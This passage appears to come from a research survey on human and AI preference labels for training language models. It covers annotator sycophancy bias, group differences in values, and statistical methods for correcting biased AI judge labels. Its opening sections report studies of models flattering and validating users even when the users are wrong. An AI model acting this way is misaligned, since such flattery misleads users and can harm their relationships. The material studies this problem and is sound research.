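In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured whether people prefer validation even when the user's claim doesn't deserve it, because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. They used Gemini 3 Flash to grade 41,783 examples from three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers imagined they had written the request and chose the more helpful response. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own messages. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values and has labels from annotators in five countries. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating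 one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Annotators have only a weak overall preference for responses that validate the user, and part of that preference comes from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simple theory that models flatter users because annotators like flattery. But a reward model could still learn from those cases to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

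The Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the most worrying. Arena voters may prefer validation more because the claims are their own, but the comparison can't establish this because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. The measurements also depend on an AI grader, although it matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items.

People can prefer flattery that harms them. In experiments first reported in 2025, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If these ratings were used as preference labels, training would favour the sycophantic model.

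AI labels may also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement, including empathy and supportiveness. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is modest, and rubrics for randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. Still, a developer could make a model more sycophantic by asking an AI judge to reward a value as harmless as empathy.

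### The user and the outside rater

A hired annotator has to guess what the person who asked a question wanted from the answer. PRISM's ratings come from the people who had the conversations, so researchers can compare them with outsiders' ratings. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two responses, and recruited people in the United States to rate the responses from 1 to 100. Some read the responses and others heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine people rated each response in each format.

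On average, outsiders who read the responses rated them only 0.41 points higher than the original participants had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who listened rated them 7.29 points higher, and GPT-4o rated the text versions 10.29 points higher. The small difference for readers is reassuring about the general level of their ratings, but two groups can give the same average rating and still prefer different responses. Broukhim and colleagues compared only ratings with those of the original participants, not which responses each group preferred.

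The format of the task can affect which response wins, even when the words are identical. Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as expected by chance. The winner changed for 68% of prompts that made sense only after the previous turn, compared with 35% of those that stood alone. When explaining their choices, listeners mentioned the user and help more often, while readers mentioned detail more often.

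Some of these reversals must be noise, because individual ratings were unreliable. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. For one reader it was 0.24. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

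This gives 0.49 for three readers and 0.74 for nine. Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, as did most of the comparisons in InstructGPT's data. One person's ratings picked the same winner as the full panel 49–52% of the time on the prompts where GPT-4o's ratings of the two responses were closest, and 76–78% of the time where they were furthest apart. An AI label that contradicts a single human label on a close pair is therefore very weak evidence of an AI mistake.

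These results don't show whether users or outsiders make better labellers. Users know whether an answer solved their problem, but they may also enjoy hearing that they were right. Outsiders have less reason to enjoy that, but may not know what the user needed. The user's judgment seems the better guide for practical help, though a developer would probably want both judgments for advice about a quarrel.

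### Preferring a response and valuing something

Even a stable, well-informed preference can differ from what a person values. A man who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister may prefer the answer that takes his side while also believing that a good adviser should be honest with him. A preference label records which answer he liked, but not the belief about good advice that he could use to criticise his own choice.

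The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several possible targets for alignment, including a person's instructions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their interests, and moral values. Revealed preferences can depend on false beliefs, and people can want things that harm themselves or others. Better information corrects false beliefs, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than proposing that developers pick the correct moral theory.

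*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as the basis of alignment. People may hold values, such as honesty and kindness, that have no common scale, so a single reward score can misrepresent them. The paper proposes that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as standards for a good general-purpose assistant, which the people affected would agree on. For labelling, this would mean asking annotators which response better meets an agreed standard of good advice, instead of which one they like.

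But somebody has to write and interpret the standard, and a developer who overrides users' preferences in the name of their values may be imposing its own. One way to limit this risk is to ask the man, after he has cooled down, which answer he is glad to have received, though this also relies on human judgment.

### Improving human judgment

Defenders of human labels can reply that there is no other standard to use. Hosking and colleagues found crowdworkers' mistakes by reading the answers more carefully, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their AI grader against people, and Gabriel's principles depend on people endorsing them. Unless an answer can be checked directly, as with code or arithmetic, researchers can show that a human judgment is mistaken only by appealing to a better human judgment.

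This reply is convincing against the argument that AI labels are correct because human labels are flawed. It doesn't justify using quick, single labels as the standard, and it depends on whether more time and information improve people's judgments. A bias that people keep after reflection would remain in the improved labels.

The best evidence that human judgments can be improved comes from studies that gave people AI-written arguments or critiques. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Two AI models with access to the text argued for different answers and quoted from it. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading the debate, compared with 60% without it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws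 in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Both methods make human judgments depend partly on AI, so a persuasive but mistaken model could mislead the annotator.

Other changes, such as averaging over several people and varying the order of the responses, make labels more reliable but leave shared biases in place. The order needs to vary for people as well as AI judges, because raters in Broukhim and colleagues' study scored whichever response came second about 2.6 points higher.

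Some proposals have not been tested as ways to improve model training. Hosking and colleagues suggest training and rewarding a selected group of annotators, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative groups and a better balance of valid and invalid claims. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Repeating items would at least show how often annotators contradict themselves, and a developer could compare that rate with how often the AI contradicts them.

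## Testing labels against the values of different groups of people

Suppose 80% of people belong to group A and 20% to group B, and the two groups prefer the same response in 60% of comparisons and opposite responses in the rest. An AI labeller that always picks group A's choice agrees with people in A every time and with people in B 60% of the time. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92% of the time and with the majority vote 100% of the time, even though it goes against group B in every comparison where the groups disagree.

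If everyone belonged to one group, a labeller that made random mistakes in 8% of comparisons would also score 92%, and a reward model could average those mistakes out. In the two-group case, the reward model would learn A's preferences wherever the two groups disagree. A developer can tell the two cases apart only by recording who gave each human label and calculating agreement separately for each group.

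### How preferences vary between groups

PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, records who gave each rating. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about how language models should behave, then had them talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Most participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about the importance of value alignment itself, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

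The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts could be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot. The ranking also changed with the topic of conversation, and people in different regions tended to raise different topics.

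In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues drew panels of 100 people from the US participants, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels tended to pick models that suited the population as a whole better but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at the population average would therefore have preferred the all-white panels.

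In PRISM, no model came close to suiting everyone. When US participants chose between the most popular model and three randomly selected others, they picked the most popular one only 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so differences across the world's population may well be larger.

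*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers a single value, safety, in more depth. Omar and colleagues used the part called DICES-350, for which Aroyo's team aimed to recruit equal numbers of people from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from differences in what they read. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" marked it as unsafe.

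Some groups agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters were the most likely to give their group's most common answer. This could happen if White raters called more of the conversations safe, because a dominant label raises raw agreement but lowers chance-corrected agreement. After the researchers removed careless raters, each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 people, so these differences may not hold for the wider population.

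The majority vote also differed from the verdicts of Google's safety experts in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may be stricter than the public. But a majority vote will also mark a conversation as safe when 40% of raters see harm in it, and an AI labeller that matches the vote will do the same.

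### Whose judgments AI labels reproduce

An AI labeller's judgments can be closer to those of some groups than others, even if its prompt mentions no group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on texts that people had rated on five-point scales for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five points with how a group's actual ratings were spread across them.

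One of the texts, an angry Reddit comment, shows why comparing averages isn't enough. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and both groups averaged 2.5. The men all chose 2 or 3, whereas two of the women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. The study's similarity score picks up this difference:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|P_k - Q_k\big|$$

*K* is the number of points on the scale, and *P*<sub>k</sub> and *Q*<sub>k</sub> are the shares of each set of ratings at point *k* or below. The score *s* is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when the two groups are at opposite ends of the scale. For this comment, the shares are 0%, 50%, 100% and 100% for men and 50%, 50%, 75% and 75% for women. The gaps add up to 1, so *s* is 0.75.

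With no profile in the prompt, Llama 70B's prediction for this comment scored 0.76 against the men's ratings and 0.64 against the women's. Prompting the model to answer as a man raised its score against the men's ratings to 0.91. Prompting it to answer as a woman raised its score against the women's ratings only to 0.67, because it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the top rating, which one of the women had chosen.

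Across all the texts, instruction-tuned models, the kind developers use as labellers, scored 0.047 higher on average with White annotators than with Black annotators, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one point. The gap was 0.089 for the same model families before instruction tuning. Every model was closer to college-educated annotators than to those with a high-school education, but the models were about equally close to men and women.

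One way to try to make labels reflect a group's values is to ask the AI to answer as a member of that group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that, with instruction-tuned models, this moved the labels closer to the judgments of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. These opposite effects cancelled out, so there was little change on average. The split between groups was largest for offensiveness, where profiles that combined two traits widened it.

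Each text had only about six ratings, so the spread of a group's ratings on any one text comes from very few people. The researchers therefore checked their group comparisons with a measure that ignores spread, the share of texts on which the model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one. The tasks involved rating single texts, so the study doesn't show how large the same bias would be in preference labels.

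*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) found a similar pattern on a different task with 26 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models and 500 people judged 25 quantities that matter in law, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models and half of the people gave a "reasonable" amount, and the other half of the people gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they tended to favour governments and companies, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and say they need confirming.

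The models' answers also varied less than people's. This is partly expected, because 20 answers from one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people. A developer who labels a whole dataset with one model also gets labels that vary less than people's would.

### Comparing the public with a written standard

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares what people want with the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. OpenAI chose prompts whose ideal response was debatable. It then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and called this setup the Model Spec Ranker.

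On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on prompts about honesty, uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in prompts about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends on the Model Spec, on how GPT-5 read it, and on GPT-5's earlier training, and the survey can't show how much each contributed. Suppose most participants prefer a response that firmly rejects a conspiracy theory, while GPT-5 prefers a neutral one. The Model Spec may call for neutrality, or GPT-5 may have read a vague passage too strictly. OpenAI concedes that its rule about helping with requests from across the opinion spectrum can be read in many ways, which could produce different rankings.

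Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because GPT-5 had already trained on data about human preferences and might have ranked many of the responses as people did even without the Model Spec. Having it rank them again without the document would show how much the document contributed, and repeating the test with other models would show how much the results depend on which model is used.

Other research suggests that labels depend a good deal on which judge assigns them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three AI judges the full Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68–77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for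 more than two labellers, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude classed the omission of well-established science as an inaccuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than from carelessness. They had designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests.

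Some groups of participants could also have agreed with the ranker much less often than the 80% average. OpenAI left disagreements among participants to later research and concentrated on preferences that most of them shared. Where these preferences differed from the Model Spec, OpenAI changed the Spec in some places and declined to in others. One reason for declining was that participants had judged single responses without considering wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation.

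### Turning people's criteria into scores

A ranking doesn't show why people prefer a response, so Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (*CoVal*, 2026) also had participants in the same survey rate written criteria for each prompt, from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (a response should do this). Participants could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each.

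The fuller of its two scoring methods, CoVal-full, gives response *y* the score

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{criteria met by } y} \bar{r}_i\, n_i^{1/4}$$

where *r̄*<sub>i</sub> is the average rating of criterion *i*, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of people who rated it, and *S*<sub>max</sub> is the highest total a response could reach. A criterion that 16 people rated at 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12 before scaling. One that a single person wrote and rated at 10 contributes 10, almost as much. If half of the raters give a criterion 8 and the other half −8, it contributes nothing, so the score treats a bitterly disputed criterion like one that nobody cares about.

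The shorter method, CoVal-core, keeps up to four popular criteria that don't conflict and scores a response by the share of them it meets. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full criteria included one to avoid religious commentary unless asked and another to explain the Islamic context, but the core list has neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core criteria often reflect the dominant views in their sample.

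The researchers tested the scores in a follow-up with 982 people, 685 from the original survey and 297 new participants from 31 countries. For each of 140 prompts, they took the response that people had liked best and had a language model rewrite it twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once to improve it without seeing the criteria. Participants ranked all three versions. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring version in a pair a little over 60% of the time. But when the researchers averaged the rankings for each prompt, the CoVal-full scores matched the average order for 75% of pairs, and the CoVal-core scores for 76%.

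The two figures differ because individuals often disagree with the crowd. Suppose that in every pair, 72% of people agree with the crowd's choice, and that the score matches the crowd's choice in 75% of pairs. The score then predicts an individual's choice in 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61% of cases. Even a score that always matched the crowd would be right about individuals only 72% of the time. The crowd figure doesn't show whether the other 28% are different people for each prompt or the same minority every time.

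The scores matched the crowd's order less often on the original four responses, in 61% of pairs for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core, even though the same people had supplied both the rankings and the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of responses are hard to compare. The follow-up may have been easier because one of its three versions was meant to meet the criteria.

### When the public writes the principles

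In the studies so far, people judged responses that a developer had selected. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, instead had 1,002 US adults propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, then trained a model on the result. The voting platform, Polis, sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers ranked each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in every group *g*:

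$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

In the population from the start of this section, suppose 98% of group A and 60% of group B agree with one statement, and 86% of both groups agree with another. The first has more support overall (90% against 86%) but a lower consensus score (0.59 against 0.74). Huang and colleagues used a cutoff of about 0.72, so only the second would have become a principle. The method protects a minority only if its members vote alike, because Polis forms groups from votes and not from traits such as ethnicity.

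About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using at the time. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the principles.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness scores differed by a barely significant 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. On BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories.

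However, its answers to questions from US opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. If they are right, following people's wishes about how a chatbot should behave made its answers less like the answers people give themselves. The model would score lower for this on a test that rewards mirroring public opinion.

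### Majority, group or spread

In the example, groups A and B differ on 40% of comparisons, and no label can satisfy both groups on those. The best labeller therefore depends on how a developer thinks those comparisons should be treated.

| Labels in disputed comparisons | Agreement with group A | Agreement with group B | Agreement with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A's choice | 100% | 60% | 92% |
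| A's choice 80% of the time | 92% | 68% | 87% |
| Each group's choice half the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The labeller in the top row matches the majority, and no other labeller can agree with more people overall. Matching the majority is easy to defend when a product needs one default and little is at stake, but not when the answers mainly affect group B. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving the affected group's labels more weight in cases like this.

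The labeller in the bottom row matches both groups equally well, partly because it agrees with A less. A developer can apply this criterion by running an agreement test within each group, as Omar and colleagues did with AltRA-Test. Somebody must first decide which groups to include, and most datasets contain too few labels to test small groups. On questions of fact, the criterion can also reduce fidelity. If most of group B believes a false claim about vaccines, labels that match B's choices will favour that claim.

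A developer can also choose something between the best average and equal treatment. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, prove that choosing labels to maximise average accuracy can leave one group below an acceptable minimum, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum. They propose maximising

$$J = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

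where *U*<sub>i</sub> measures from 0 to 1 how accurately the labels represent person *i*, *w*<sub>i</sub> is that person's weight, and ε is a small constant. With equal weights and ρ = 1, this amounts to maximising the average. Lower values of ρ give priority to people whom the labels represent badly. At one of the paper's settings (ρ = −5, ε = 0.5), a small improvement for someone at 0.5 counts about 7.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. Ding and colleagues trained policies only on the synthetic preferences of invented personas, so their results don't show how much real minorities would gain.

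The labeller in the middle row reproduces the spread of opinion, since 80% of people hold A's view. The Statistical Turing Test is a suitable test of whether a labeller does this, because an AI fails if it makes a panel more uniform. Some of the spread in human labels is noise, though, because the same person can rate the same answer differently from one day to the next. Imitating that noise does not improve a labeller.

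Training can also erase the spread of people's preferences, even when the labels reproduce it perfectly. As in the earlier example of long and short responses, a policy trained with only a weak penalty for drifting from its starting version will almost always write the response that most labels favour. A developer who wants the policy to reflect the spread therefore has to test its answers as well as the labels.

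All three criteria compare only the two given responses. Group B may gain more from a third response that both groups can accept, just as group-aware consensus is used to find principles that both groups can accept. If no such response exists, a developer could train more than one model. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each with different values. The developer could then use group B's labels to train a separate default, so that group B isn't outvoted every time.

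## Using a few human labels to correct many AI labels

A developer can't measure an AI judge's bias from its labels alone. If the judge usually picks model A's answers, A may be better, or it may write the long answers that the judge favors, and the labels would look the same either way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that separating bias from quality using only the comparisons requires a prior assumption. To estimate the bias, a developer needs trusted labels for some of the comparisons or an experiment with specially paired responses.

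A small set of human labels can correct an estimate based on many AI labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced one method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. A developer labels many comparisons with AI, has people label a random subset, and subtracts the average gap between the AI and human labels on that subset from the AI-based estimate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians already had the same estimator under another name.

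### Correcting a win rate

Let *s* be 1 if people prefer model A's answer in a comparison and 0 otherwise, and let *s̃* be the same for the AI label. With *N* comparisons that only the AI labelled and *n* that people labelled too, the corrected win rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde s_j), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s - s)}{n}$$

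This estimate is right on average however bad the AI labels are, because it adds their bias once and subtracts it once.

Suppose the AI labels favour model A in 62% of 20,000 comparisons. On another 500 comparisons, labelled by both the AI and people, the AI labels favour A in 60%, the human labels favour A in 54%, and the two disagree on 22%. The AI labels therefore overstate A's win rate by six points on these 500, and subtracting that from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 56%. Nearly all of the variance in this estimate comes from the 500 comparisons with human labels. That part is (0.22 − 0.06²)/500, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The human labels alone have a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding the 20,000 AI labels barely reduces it.

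The trouble is that the formula trusts the AI labels too much. By the AI's reckoning, the 500 pairs were two points less favourable to A than the 20,000. The formula therefore raises people's 54% by the full two points, although people's choices follow the AI's only loosely. A weight λ fixes this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde s_j\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

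In the example, people and the AI both chose A on 46% of the 500 pairs, so the covariance is 0.46 − 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.136 and the best weight is 0.55. With that weight, the estimate of how often people choose A rises by only 1.1 points, from 54% to 55.1%.

| Labels used | Win rate of A | Standard error | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 62.0% | 0.3 | 61.3–62.7% | – |
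| 500 human only | 54.0% | 2.2 | 49.6–58.4% | 500 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 2.1 | 51.9–60.1% | about 560 |
| Both, λ = 0.55 | 55.1% | 1.9 | 51.5–58.8% | about 720 |

The AI labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it lies entirely above the estimate from human labels. Based on the human labels alone, people could still prefer the other model. The weighted correction almost rules that out.

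*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the win rate in a different way, using the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer A (85% in the example) and on pairs where they prefer the other model (70%). The corrected win rate is 57.7%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is larger than the error from using the human labels alone. The method is more useful when A's win rate differs between the two sets of comparisons but the judge's two accuracies do not. The correction divides by the amount by which the sum of the two accuracies exceeds 100%, so a judge close to chance requires a much larger human sample.

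### How many human labels a judge can save

With plenty of AI labels, each human label is as useful as 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between AI and human labels. If both kinds of label favour each model half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs therefore makes 500 human labels as useful as about 595. One that agrees on 85%, as GPT-4 did with the MT-Bench experts when ties were left out, makes them as useful as about 980. Noise in the human labels also limits the gain. If people are right only 85% of the time, as in the earlier example, even a perfect judge makes their labels slightly less than twice as useful.

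In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer but also marks an equal number of right answers wrong. Half of its "wrong" marks are then mistakes, because the judge makes as many errors as the model. In this case, ρ² is 0.44, and each trusted label is worth 1.8. This limit is serious for new models, which may well be better than any available judge. In experiments on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker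 ones.

They also show why a developer needs the correction even when agreement is high. At an agreement rate of *r*, the bias in a win rate can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. The judge in the example could have been off by 22 points instead of six. To use uncorrected labels to rank models only a point or two apart, a developer would need agreement above 99%, unless they knew something else about the errors. A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose every model correctly answers all the yes-or-no questions that the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The best model then disagrees with the judge most often, so it scores lowest.

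Whether using AI labels to replace some human labels saves money depends on the price of each. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimates, 20,500 AI labels would cost about $1,230, while the roughly 220 human labels they replace in the example would cost about $145. The correction makes sense if the AI labels already exist, if they have become far cheaper, or if the human labels have to come from expensive experts.

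### When the correction does harm

With λ = 1, the corrected estimate can easily be worse than one from the human labels alone. If both options are equally popular, this happens when the AI disagrees with people on more than a quarter of pairs. Lee and colleagues' AI labels for helpfulness disagreed with the human labels on 31% of pairs.

Choosing the best λ avoids this in theory, and Angelopoulos and colleagues said that the weighted method always improves on human labels alone. But a developer has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. Mani and colleagues calculated the cost of the errors in that estimate. For normally distributed scores and unlimited AI labels, the weighted method beats human labels alone only if

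$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The threshold is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.045 with 500. The correlation in the example is 0.56, so the correction is safe there. It becomes riskier if the developer splits the 500 labels into 25 topics and corrects each topic separately.

Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the win rate also makes the result look too precise. The usual formula always gives a narrower interval than human labels alone would give, even if the AI labels are random. On a dataset of protein structures, with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 trusted labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the trusted labels in half, choosing λ on one half and estimating on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging. In their tests, these intervals were as reliable as those from human labels alone. The split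 raises the required correlation, to 0.35 with 20 labels.

### Correcting the training loss

A developer who wants to train a policy needs to correct more than a single percentage. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the loss in direct preference optimization. Write ℓ(π; *z*) for the loss of policy π on a pair with label *z*. Their debiased version, DDPO, minimises

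$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi;\tilde z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big\{\ell(\pi;\tilde z_j) - \ell(\pi; z_j)\big\}$$

where *z̃* is the AI label and *z* the human one. Pairs on which the two agree contribute nothing to the correction. Where they differ, the formula subtracts the loss for the AI label and adds the loss for the human one, scaled up to stand for all the pairs that nobody checked. The weights *w* allow for human-labelled responses that came from a different model, for example in an older public dataset.

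Their guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the human-labelled pairs cover the kinds of response in the AI-labelled ones, and that AI and human labels seldom disagree. The part of the error that depends on human labels then scales with √(ν/*n*), where ν is the disagreement rate and *n* is the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed to keep this part of the error the same. A second method, DIPO, avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption by directly estimating how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of its starting version.

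To test DDPO, Xia and colleagues took datasets with known labels, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate AI labels, and restored the true labels on 20% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini then compared each policy's answers with reference answers.

| Win rate over reference answers | Before preference training | Uncorrected mix of labels | DDPO | All labels true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 48% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
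| Anthropic dialogues | 44% | 55% | 67% | 68% |

DDPO nearly closes the gap, but a reward model can average out random reversals, and these don't reproduce the bias of a labeller that favours long or heavily formatted answers. The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained only on the 20% of true labels, so it doesn't show whether the simulated AI labels helped.

Xia and colleagues ran harder tests that used a stronger model's labels in place of human ones. In a dialogue test where the two labellers agreed on 62% of pairs, DDPO raised the win rate from 72% to 79%, compared with 84% for training entirely on the stronger model's labels. In a summary test, the labellers agreed on 78% of pairs, close to the agreement between AI and people in several studies. DIPO raised the win rate there only from 77.6% to 79.0%, and to 82.4% with extra weight on the stronger model's labels.

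### Leaving some of the bias in

An unbiased correction always carries the noise of the small human sample. In the win-rate example, the standard error would stay at 1.9 points even if the number of AI labels rose from 20,000 to infinity. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore corrects only part of the bias.

Training moves a model's parameters in small steps, each along a gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. At each step, ABC-Align computes a gradient *g*<sub>H</sub> from the human labels, *g*<sub>A</sub> from AI labels on the same pairs, and *G*<sub>A</sub> from AI labels on the larger set, and combines them:

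$$\hat g = a\,g_H + b\,G_A + (1-a-b)\,g_A$$

With *a* = 1 the result is unbiased, whatever *b* is. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the policy trains on AI labels alone. In between, a share 1 − *a* of the AI labels' bias *B* remains. With plenty of AI labels, the value that minimises the total error is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where *S*/*n* is the lowest variance that any unbiased correction of this kind can reach. The same formula works for a win rate. In the example *S*/*n* is about 0.00034, so if the true bias is six points, *a* should be 0.91 and the developer should correct nearly all of it. If it is one point, *a* should be 0.23, because measuring so small a bias with 500 labels would add more error than removing it would save.

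Nobody knows *B* in advance, so the method estimates the quantities it needs and adjusts *a* and *b* during training. It assumes that the human-labelled and AI-labelled examples come from the same source.

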